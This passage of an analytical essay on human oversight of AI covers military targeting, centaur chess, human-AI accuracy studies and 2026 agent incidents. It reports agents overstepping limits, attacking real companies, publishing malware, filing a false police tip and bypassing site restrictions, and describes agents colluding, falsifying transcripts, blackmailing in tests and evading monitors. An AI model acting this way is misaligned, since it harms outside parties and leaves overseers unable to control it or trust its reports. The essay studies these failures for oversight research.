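These accounts are partly compatible. An old record could have entered Maven, appeared among its recommendations, and reached commanders who ignored a warning in another program. But CNN's report of repeated warnings is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that staff expected a warning from the software and didn't get one, unless different people saw different systems. All three accounts rest on anonymous sources, some of whom may want to shift blame to analysts, commanders or software.

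The official findings could settle some of this, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections in November. Retired General David Petraeus said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was not a finding of the inquiry.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). According to the mission, US forces meant to hit that building but failed to establish what it was. The mission called this failure "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*).

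### Was speed the cause?

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that asking whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow. Even if AI did not create the false record, it made the record more dangerous by quickly turning old data into proposed strikes and leaving less room for doubt. They describe the delays in a slower process as useful friction that gives people time to check facts and consider the law. The laws of war require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is military.

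The argument is convincing as a general warning, but having more time had not protected the school either. People had about seven years between 2019 and 2026 to correct the record, most of them in peacetime. A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, whose testimony Woodcock and Dorsey cite, said that targets were supposed to be revalidated every three to five years but that managers tolerated much longer gaps. Another hour just before the strike would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to look at new images or search for the school online.

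Even so, the shortage of time at Minab was very different from the shortage in the Patriot batteries, because the target was a building and not something approaching at twice the speed of sound. The United States also chose the day the war began, so it could have checked its fixed targets first or left the unchecked ones for later. An optional procedure called target vetting tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it for the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether anyone ordered it in this case.

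Defenders of a fast opening attack can reply that delay helps the enemy. Striking many targets at once stops an enemy from moving its forces, repairing its defences or firing back, and a day's warning could get some of the attackers killed. This is a good argument for hitting an air-defence radar or a mobile launcher immediately. It is weaker for a fixed building, though people and equipment inside may leave once the war starts. The need for speed is also at least as good a reason to finish the checks beforehand as to leave them out.

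Central Command has since changed its procedures. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also strengthened its reviews of planned targets. These changes are sensible because software can compare thousands of old and new images when people don't have time to. But Maven still cannot correct the official database by itself, and staff who trusted its recommendations too much may also be too quick to accept a target when it flags no problem.

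### When a decision can wait

Speed rules out a human decision on an action when the harm will arrive before a person can understand the situation and respond, and doing nothing in the meantime is dangerous. Both conditions hold when a fighter is diving at the ground, and in a heavy missile attack, where even a well-informed crew could not judge each track separately.

In those cases people have to decide earlier. They can choose which errors to risk, as Santoro recommends, limit where and when the automatic mode may operate, and practise switching it off. A Patriot commander who knows that the enemy has few missiles and that many friendly aircraft are flying could require crews to hold fire unless they have a second source of information. The commander would have to accept in advance that this exposes the battery to more risk from a real missile.

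If only the first condition is true, the machine should usually stop and wait. A coding agent could delete a database faster than any person can object, but the deletion can safely wait until morning. Waiting may cost money or annoy people, and a company may fear losing to a competitor whose agents don't wait. A person can still make the decision despite these drawbacks, which should be weighed against the possible damage.

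Many military targets lie between these extremes. A mobile launcher may leave within ten minutes, which is long enough for a prepared commander to make one decision but not fifty. The pace of attacks could then depend on how many targets people can properly review, with the most urgent reviewed first. US Directive 3000.09 is worded flexibly, which leaves commanders to decide how much time they need to exercise judgment.

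When there are too few reviewers, management by exception lets strikes go ahead unchecked, while management by consent slows the campaign down. For fixed targets, the software could block any site whose record hasn't been revalidated for more than five years, and require someone outside the chain of command to lift the block. If the reports about the age of the record are right, such a rule would have kept the school off the list on 28 February until someone looked at a recent photograph.

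## Does a person still add anything when the machine is better?

A reviewer with plenty of time and up-to-date information can still make a decision worse by overruling a machine that was right. Once the machine handles even unusual cases better than people do, a person who checks it mostly adds a second, weaker opinion, which may or may not help. Chess players faced this problem earlier than most.

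### The rise and decline of centaur chess

Kasparov, in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls playing 32 chess computers at the same time in Hamburg in 1985 and winning every game. In 1997 he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue. The next year, in León, Spain, he tried "advanced chess", in which each player had a PC running chess software. He hoped that combining human and machine would produce the best chess ever played. He drew the match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier without computers. His advantage in calculating tactics disappeared once both players had a machine to do it.

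In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers. At first the centaur teams, in which a person and a machine choose moves together, did as Kasparov expected. A strong player with an ordinary laptop beat Hydra, a chess supercomputer playing alone. But two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament with three computers, beating grandmasters who also had computers.

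The amateurs were skilled at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into particular positions. This skill outweighed the grandmasters' understanding of chess and other teams' greater computing power. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

This result shows that careful operators could work around the weaknesses of 2005 chess engines, and that doing so took less knowledge of chess than expected. People still quote it as evidence that a human-machine team will beat a machine, but it doesn't support a claim that broad.

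Engines have since lost most of those weaknesses. In a later book, discussed in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Kasparov calls the period when people and machines could really compete a tiny dot on the timeline, after which machines will always be better.

Correspondence chess is the closest thing to a permanent freestyle tournament, because players may use engines and have days to think about a move. Strong players now draw most of their games. They can be hard to rank even in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings are little use. In one World Cup final, seven players played each other twice, for 42 games in all, between August 2022 and June 2026. According to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026), the organisers needed the extra tie-break they had added, which favoured the player with the lower rating.

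Whatever a correspondence chess player still adds to an engine is now rarely enough to win a game against another player with an engine. These draws don't prove that the person adds nothing. Perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw, so a slightly better team may have no way to show that it is better.

### When an override helps

A short calculation shows why the advantage shrank. Suppose a machine answers correctly with probability *a*, and a person accepts or replaces each answer. The person corrects a share *d* of the machine's errors and replaces a share *f* of its correct answers with wrong ones.

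The team can be right in two ways. Either the machine was right and the person left its answer alone, which has probability *a*(1 − *f*), or the machine was wrong and the person corrected it, which has probability (1 − *a*)*d*. So the team's accuracy is:

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

This is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*d* is greater than *af*, so overrides help only if *d*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The table shows the results for a person who corrects 30% of the machine's errors and spoils 5% of its correct answers, so *d*/*f* is 6.

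| Accuracy of the machine alone | Ratio *d*/*f* needed | Accuracy with this person |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 69.0% |
| 83% | 4.9 | 84.0% |
| 90% | 9 | 88.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.4% |

The person is equally skilled in every row. But when the machine is 99% accurate, only ten of every thousand answers are wrong. The person corrects three of those and changes about 50 of the 990 correct answers to wrong ones.

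One remedy is to let the person override only the answers the machine flags as doubtful. If a machine is 99% accurate overall but 85% accurate on the cases it flags, the person must be about 5.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one to break even on those cases, rather than 99 times. This works only if the machine is more likely to be wrong on the cases it flags.

Another remedy is to require several people to agree. Suppose each reviewer answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and the reviewers' errors are independent of each other and of the machine's. A single reviewer who always insisted on their own answer would have a ratio of 0.70/0.30, or 2.3. If two reviewers must agree before they overrule the machine, the ratio rises to 0.49/0.09, or 5.4. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches gets some of the same benefit.

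With six reviewers, the ratio is about 160, enough to improve on a machine that is 99% accurate. But all six would agree on the right answer in only 12% of the machine's errors, so they would add a net four or five correct answers in every 10,000. Real reviewers would probably add less, since people's errors often overlap with the machine's, as they did in Anthropic's permission trial.

The formula also counts every mistake equally, which is wrong for many safety checks. If a missed error does *H* of harm and a spoiled answer does *S*, the ratio needed becomes *a*/(1 − *a*) × *S*/*H*. If the machine is 99% accurate, a person whose ratio is only 1 breaks even when a missed error is 99 times as bad as a spoiled answer. A person who can stop an action can therefore be worth having when a person who can replace the answer is not, because stopping a harmless command causes a minute's delay, while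 replacing a correct diagnosis may kill a patient.

### People, machines and both

Experiments that measure people alone, AI alone and the two together generally fit the formula. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

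The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people beat the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI beat people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Two of the tasks illustrate the difference, one described by Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, and the other by MIT Sloan:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
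|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so both required the same ratio, 2.7. To reach 90% accuracy on the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they never spoiled a correct answer. On the hotel reviews, the overrides did more harm than good. For example, if people corrected 30% of the AI's errors, they must also have spoiled about 17% of its correct answers.

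Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on decision tasks but gained 0.19 on creation tasks, such as producing a text or an image. The gain is uncertain, because only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks and the estimate was not clearly different from zero. The difference between the two types of task is better established. A likely reason is that people and AI can do different parts of a creative job, with the person saying what a text is for and the AI drafting it. In a decision task, both usually answer the same question, and someone has to pick between the answers.

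These experiments are an old baseline, since most came before current language models. People in them usually made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so the results provide little evidence about teams in which the machine decides and calls on a person for some cases.

A newer study of medical diagnosis involved no overrides. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that researchers combined more than 40,000 diagnoses that doctors and AI systems had made separately for over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than all-doctor or all-AI groups, because doctors and AI systems make systematically different errors.

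This is the best recent evidence that people who are less accurate than a machine can still improve the result. It also suggests that they can do so when they don't have to decide whether to trust the machine. None of the doctors had to, so automation bias could not affect their answers. However, the best results came from groups with several doctors, and few hospitals can put several doctors on every case. A person's vote also loses value as the machine improves. In the earlier example, a joint veto by two reviewers improves the results of a machine that is 80% accurate but worsens those of one that is 90% accurate.

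Results for AI agents are less clear. In He and colleagues' experiment with everyday tasks, involving people in both planning and execution made no reliable difference to the success rate.

### How far ahead the machine is in diagnosis

Microsoft has published some of the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between AI and doctors. Its system MAI-DxO works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests before it makes a diagnosis. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) reported that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while a panel of 21 doctors managed 19.9%. The comparison was unfair to the doctors because, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, they could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI.

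In the larger study described in Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), doctors had reference materials. MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the very hard cases and the doctors in 36%. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and they scored 47%. These gaps are smaller than the first study suggested but still very large. The study tested the doctors and MAI-DxO separately, so it doesn't show whether adding a doctor would make the AI's diagnoses better or worse.

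A doctor would find it hard to improve on the machine. If the doctor's knowledge were unrelated to the machine's errors, the doctor would know the right answer in 36% of the cases the machine got wrong, or about 6% of all cases. Correcting those would be useful, but to raise overall accuracy the doctor would also have to spoil fewer than about 7% of the machine's correct answers, despite being wrong in about 64% of those cases when working alone. So when the machine was right and the doctor disagreed, the doctor would have to give way about eight times out of nine.

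Doctors can do this only if they have some sign of when they are right. In a simulated case, the doctor and the machine can obtain the same facts, but at a bedside the doctor may notice that the patient is frightened of a relative, or learn that the patient stopped taking their tablets last week. An override based on a fact the machine did not have is much more likely to be correct than one based on a different reading of the same facts. Better still, the doctor can give the machine the missing fact and ask again.

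### Guiding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

People may contribute for longer at the policy level. Two attempts on the same mathematical problem in 2026 offer some evidence.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. In August Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked Claude to attack the problem, in messages that were mostly encouragement. Claude did not prove the hypothesis but found a new result about the zeros. According to Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, it raised a lower limit on the share of zeros known to lie on the line to 67.2%, after trying 650 ideas that failed.

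On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the problem and had tried to learn every tool that might help. By his account, he saw that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the search to a setting in the real problem where they might do the same. Claude then supplied much of the technical skill, including a crucial choice of how many times to repeat one construction. Alpöge says he has little command of one of the fields involved, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

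Here the person contributed a plan, drawing on years of knowledge and a sense of which analogies were worth pursuing. The machine was better at most of the steps but still benefited from someone choosing the direction. Claude also suggested a strategic idea near the end, so the strategy did not come only from the person.

The comparison between August and November is only suggestive. The second attempt involved months of work by an expert and may have benefited from better models. Nobody knows how many other guided attempts failed. Alpöge's guidance was part of how the proof came about, but a single success cannot show that Claude would have failed without him.

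The case is stronger evidence about who needs to check the result, because a human reviewer could have added almost nothing to the checks that were done. Alpöge could announce the proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it because it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four separate checks, each covering all or part of the proof's 175,187 files, found no errors.

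Rubinstein added something the computer could not when he set out the main theorems as they appear in Lean and explained why they match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement is the one mathematicians intended.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Most plans cannot be checked the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. An organisation that funds safety research, for instance, has to choose between proposals before anyone knows which will succeed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make such choices the way experienced researchers do.

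Researchers scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments and proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, a model's score could be off by about 10 points either way.

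Newer models have not closed the gap. Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026) and found that two newer models scored near chance and one, Astra, scored below it. Astra's score fits a wider complaint about OpenAI's strongest public model. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted it to do. Evidently, the ability to reach goals and the ability to choose them don't always improve together.

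But TASTE measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong, so a model with better judgment would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. The researchers also agreed much less before the selection, with estimated agreement of 53% before they discussed the proposals and 68% for confident judgments afterwards. On a typical pair of proposals, one researcher's choice may therefore be a weak guide to another's, let alone to which project would succeed. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

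*IdeaTaste* (2026) used a different standard, the research that people went on to do. It gave six AI models the literature of four research fields as it stood in 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with papers from 2026. The proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the human research but rarely matched its concrete approaches. In blind ratings by experts, the AI proposals fell furthest behind the human ones on expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so most of them were probably weak ideas rather than opportunities that people had missed.

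If *IdeaTaste* is right, the human advantage lies more in turning a promising area into a workable plan than in naming the area. Alpöge's contribution was similar. Many people knew the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, but he had an idea of how to go about it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found almost the opposite in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small AI models. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods and reading one another's results. For seven of the problems, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also proposed methods, with up to eight hours for each idea.

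The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. The contest favoured the agents, because they could test and improve their methods while the researchers could not, and because the winning score was the best of about 150 attempts.

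A second comparison is more relevant to the policy level. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well, so having an expert choose the initial plan made no measurable difference. However, all the agents had read research by people, and those given a human idea could abandon it after a fair trial.

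The difference in feedback probably explains much of the conflict between these results. Chen and colleagues' agents got a score after about 30 minutes of training, so they could recover from a poor starting direction. A failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis gets no score, and it may take years to learn whether a research programme was worthwhile. The harder it is to measure progress, the more a good initial plan matters. Chen and colleagues accept that their result may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

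Even with quick feedback, people had to decide what the agents should improve. They chose the ten problems and the benchmarks, and banned methods such as copying a stronger model. These choices mattered because when agents optimised a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. Enforcing the rules no longer fell mainly to people. Chen and colleagues used AI monitors for this and found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts.

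### Choosing ends without being the better predictor

Some of these decisions depend on what people prefer rather than on who is more accurate. Chen and colleagues measured whether their methods damaged a model's other abilities. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five cases. The drops passed the automatic check because they were within the test's margin of error. If they are real, someone has to decide whether a model that deceives less but follows instructions less well is an improvement. More computing power would make it possible to measure the trade-off better, but not to determine which side to prefer.

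The override formula assumes that an answer is right or wrong regardless of what the person wants. That is true of a diagnosis or the route of an incoming missile, but not of a patient's choice between a treatment that gives them more time to live and one that leaves them well enough to travel. A machine may predict both outcomes better than any doctor, but that doesn't entitle it to make the choice. The research leader can likewise decide that her students come before journalists, even if her correspondence agent forecasts the students' progress better than she does.

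A sceptic can reply that people are often wrong about their own goals. An AI system that learned from years of the research leader's decisions might predict what she will later regret better than she can. That is a good reason for the system to warn her, but a weaker reason to let it decide, because she is the one who has to answer to her students and she can change her mind about what matters. A system that predicts from her past choices would treat that change as an error.

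The sceptic has a stronger point about choices that rest on a hidden factual mistake. A patient who refuses an operation because they think it kills one person in five, when it kills one in a thousand, is relying on a false prediction. The patient has authority over the goal, but that belief should still be open to correction. A sensible division is for the machine to forecast the outcome of each option and for the person to choose among those outcomes. The decision about Santoro's white van divides in the same way. People set the threshold, and whoever estimates best, person or machine, supplies the probability.

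People may sometimes want to keep authority over single actions even when this makes decisions less accurate. If a machine is right 99% of the time, and a person corrects 20% of its errors but spoils 1% of its correct answers, the formula gives about eight more mistakes per thousand decisions than the machine would make alone. A country might accept that in criminal trials because it believes that a person should judge another person. The extra mistakes would be hard to justify in calculating drug doses, where patients gain nothing in return.

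A person's authority to choose goals can also become a formality. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment made the final choice, yet they usually picked the option the agent favoured. A machine that writes the forecasts and selects the options can determine most of the outcome before the person chooses. To keep a real choice, the research leader would have to make up her mind before she sees the agent's proposal, ask what the agent left out, and get important forecasts from a second system that has not seen the first one's recommendation.

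## Do goals and limits stated in advance hold?

The research leader may know better than any machine what her correspondence is for, but that does not help if her agent does something else. Incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 included all four failures that Baum and colleagues distinguish: instructions that omitted a case, instructions that a machine misread, instructions that it understood but did not follow, and work that nobody checked in time.

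### Security tests that reached real companies

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can break into computer systems. In a typical exercise, the model gets a description of a made-up company and has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from its network. The model runs without the safeguards of the released version, so the tests are safe only if the network has no connection to outside systems.

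According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each model's instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other and left some of the networks connected to the internet. Three models broke into real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 took data from a company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

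The instructions set a goal but no limit on where to look for the data. Their writers assumed that a closed network would impose that limit.

Anthropic found the three incidents on 24 July, months after the earliest one in April. A disclosure by OpenAI had prompted it to search 141,006 test runs. The two victims it had managed to contact had noticed nothing. In September, Anthropic's fuller assessment added a fourth incident, from January, which the July search had missed and which had gone undetected for about seven months.

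People at two levels could have prevented much of this. At the constraint level, someone could have tested whether the connection was really closed. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened on a closed network. The runs also lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough for a person to step in if an alarm had sounded. At the action level, Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realized that the repository was real, given the lengths Mythos 5 went to in order to publish its package. Requiring approval before publishing anything would have given a person a fair chance to stop the package, provided approval requests were rare.

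### Misunderstanding or disobedience?

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values, because it thought the models were mistaken about where they were and had followed the exercise's instructions. By September it had changed its mind and regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now blamed recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight.

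To distinguish between the explanations, researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A sentence stating which systems it was allowed to attack might therefore have prevented much of the harm.

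Mythos 5, by contrast, barely changed its actions when there were clearer signs that it was on the real internet. It acknowledged possible harm more often, but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Early in the original run, it had noted in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", yet it still went past that limit. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

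These reruns come close to directly testing the tracking condition, which requires a system to act differently when the relevant reasons change. Opus 4.7 responded to whether it had authorisation, while Mythos 5 hardly responded to growing evidence that its victims were real. Ordinary users don't have such a test. They can read an agent's log to see the reasons it gave, but in this case those reasons misled even Anthropic at first.

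The open connection is also only a partial explanation. Testers in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise deliberately allowed internet access, and Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### Forms and restrictions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases that came to light in October, some of them from Claude's everyday use inside the company. They include a model submitting a sensitive form, running commands on someone else's server, and reaching data that a website had restricted. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction to reach the goal, although people had assumed that an agent would stop at one.

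Anthropic judged the impact of Claude's unintended actions to be minimal. But IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, which included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

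If a rule had required a person to review every form addressed to an outside body before submission, that person could probably have stopped the tip in seconds, because it takes no expertise to see that an AI model has not witnessed a murder. Anthropic chose a blunter remedy, cutting live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

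### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

The largest incident began at OpenAI on 8 July, when the company launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had specified that each agent should exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. It wrongly assumed that the agents could not reach one another and that the exercises were possible.

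Agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat and found each other. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. By 11 July, about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the exercise was scored. They joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, so it found out within 13 days of the first message. That is much faster than Anthropic's detection, but the agents had a general method of cheating within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026). Activity on the board had fallen sharply by the end of 13 July, although Wijk and colleagues could not establish why so many runs ended on the 12th.

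A person approving each command could not have kept up with so many agents. But the attack started more than two days after the first message. Anyone who learned on 9 July that supposedly isolated agents were talking to each other would have had enough reason to shut them down, even without understanding the messages.

| Incident | Omitted | Misread | Not followed | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
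| Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's tests | Which systems were in bounds | The model took a real company for part of the exercise | In part, since it knew the company was real | Up to three months |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests | Which systems were in bounds | The model called the internet a simulation | The main failure | Up to three months |
| Real websites | What to do at a restriction, in some cases | The model may have taken restrictions for obstacles | The main failure | Two months in one case |
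| OpenAI's agents | What to do if the exercise was impossible | OpenAI's systems did not isolate the agents as intended | The main failure | Up to 13 days |

### Teaching a model the reasons

The best evidence that stated values can hold in situations nobody listed beforehand comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026). The paper came after tests in which models faced fictional dilemmas and could act badly to achieve their goals. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

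Kutasov and colleagues trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test in which it faced the dilemma itself and could act on it, even though the training had only covered giving advice. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

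This supports Baum and colleagues' preference for an agenda that gives reasons, rather than a closed list of rules. But the research leader can't retrain her agent, so the result mostly concerns the values its developer gives it.

A model may also score well only because it has recognised the test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's tests, but that the rate rose to about 8% when researchers partly suppressed the model's internal signal that it was in a test. For a similar reason, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the blackmail tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). The separate audits in *Teaching Claude Why* reduce this worry, although a model may recognise an audit too.

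Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement, not an experimental result, and a team that investigates failures sees more of them than most people do.

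Still, it fits the year's record better. Anthropic said in May that blackmail had disappeared from its newer models, but Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 attacked real companies that same spring and summer. Anthropic has also published newer case studies of agents that altered records or hid changes to code. *Teaching Claude Why* shows that some training carries over to situations very different from those it covered, but it doesn't let a user predict whether the training will carry over to the next unfamiliar one.

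Training seems to be making failures rarer. In a simulated copy of the incident involving Mythos 5, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the setting was simulated. But an agent with a 30% failure rate has a 97% chance of failing at least once in ten such occasions. To have a 95% chance of no failure in 1,000 occasions, its failure rate would have to be below about one in 20,000. Showing that the rate is this low would take about 60,000 trials without a failure, by the same rule that applies to an agent's clean record.

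### Requested and enforced limits

Instructions and trained values are requested limits, which work only if the machine follows them. Enforced limits work even if it doesn't. Examples are a network with no outside connection, an account that cannot make payments, and a broker's software that rejects orders above a cap.

Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but no such limit was enforced. The false statement gave the models a reason to treat whatever they found as part of the simulation. The research leader would make the same mistake if she told her agent that the confidential folder was locked when it was open.

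Some enforced limits also depend on judgement. Unlike a closed network, a classifier has to recognise a dangerous action, and it can be wrong. In Anthropic's tests of its safeguards against the three main incidents, the classifiers on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it took that reasoning as evidence that the setting was simulated.

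Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, added after the incidents, that blocks a dangerous action in real time, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also found other misconfigured sandboxes (the closed environments in which it runs agents), so even the simplest barrier needs someone to test it.

Applied to the correspondence agent, enforcement covers some instructions well and others not at all:

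| Instruction | Can software enforce it? | What a person still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Never send unpublished manuscripts outside the group | Mostly, by denying the agent access to the folder | Drafts that arrive as email attachments |
| Spend no more than $500 a month | Yes, at the bank | Whether the purchases made sense |
| Ask before answering a journalist | Partly, by holding replies to known media addresses | Journalists who write from private addresses |
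| Put students ahead of journalists | No | How the agent treated each group over the month |

Software enforces limits best when it can detect a breach from a single action. It can't enforce a purpose, because an agent can defeat that purpose using only permitted actions. Anthropic told its vending-machine agent to make a profit, but no permission setting could have made it do so. Gardhouse and colleagues report that a later version, with better oversight tools and a second AI agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, however, the same system ordered live fish for the machine. A spending cap would have limited its losses but would not have improved its business decisions.

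Enforcement also doesn't block routes nobody thought of, such as the one OpenAI's agents used to reach each other, and it prevents some useful work. An agent that can't open the manuscripts folder can't leak a draft, but it also can't answer a co-author's question about the third chapter. Anthropic's tests are safer without the live internet but less like how people actually use its models.

### Inspection and escalation for a person who isn't watching

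Reading a sample of an agent's work is a good way to find common faults, such as curt replies, but will probably miss rare and serious ones. Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July search involved breaking into real systems. Somebody who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance.

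To find rare failures, a person has to search the whole record for a type of event, such as any contact with a system outside an approved list, and software must do most of that searching. In its wider search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. Reading the flagged transcripts at one minute each would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work. People still have to choose what to search for and plant known failures to see whether the search finds them.

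The record also has to come from systems the agent cannot alter. OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly expected the scoring software to read them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This is another reason to build the research leader's weekly digest from the mail server's log and the bank statement.

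Models' written reasoning is also becoming less useful as a warning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Anthropic uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

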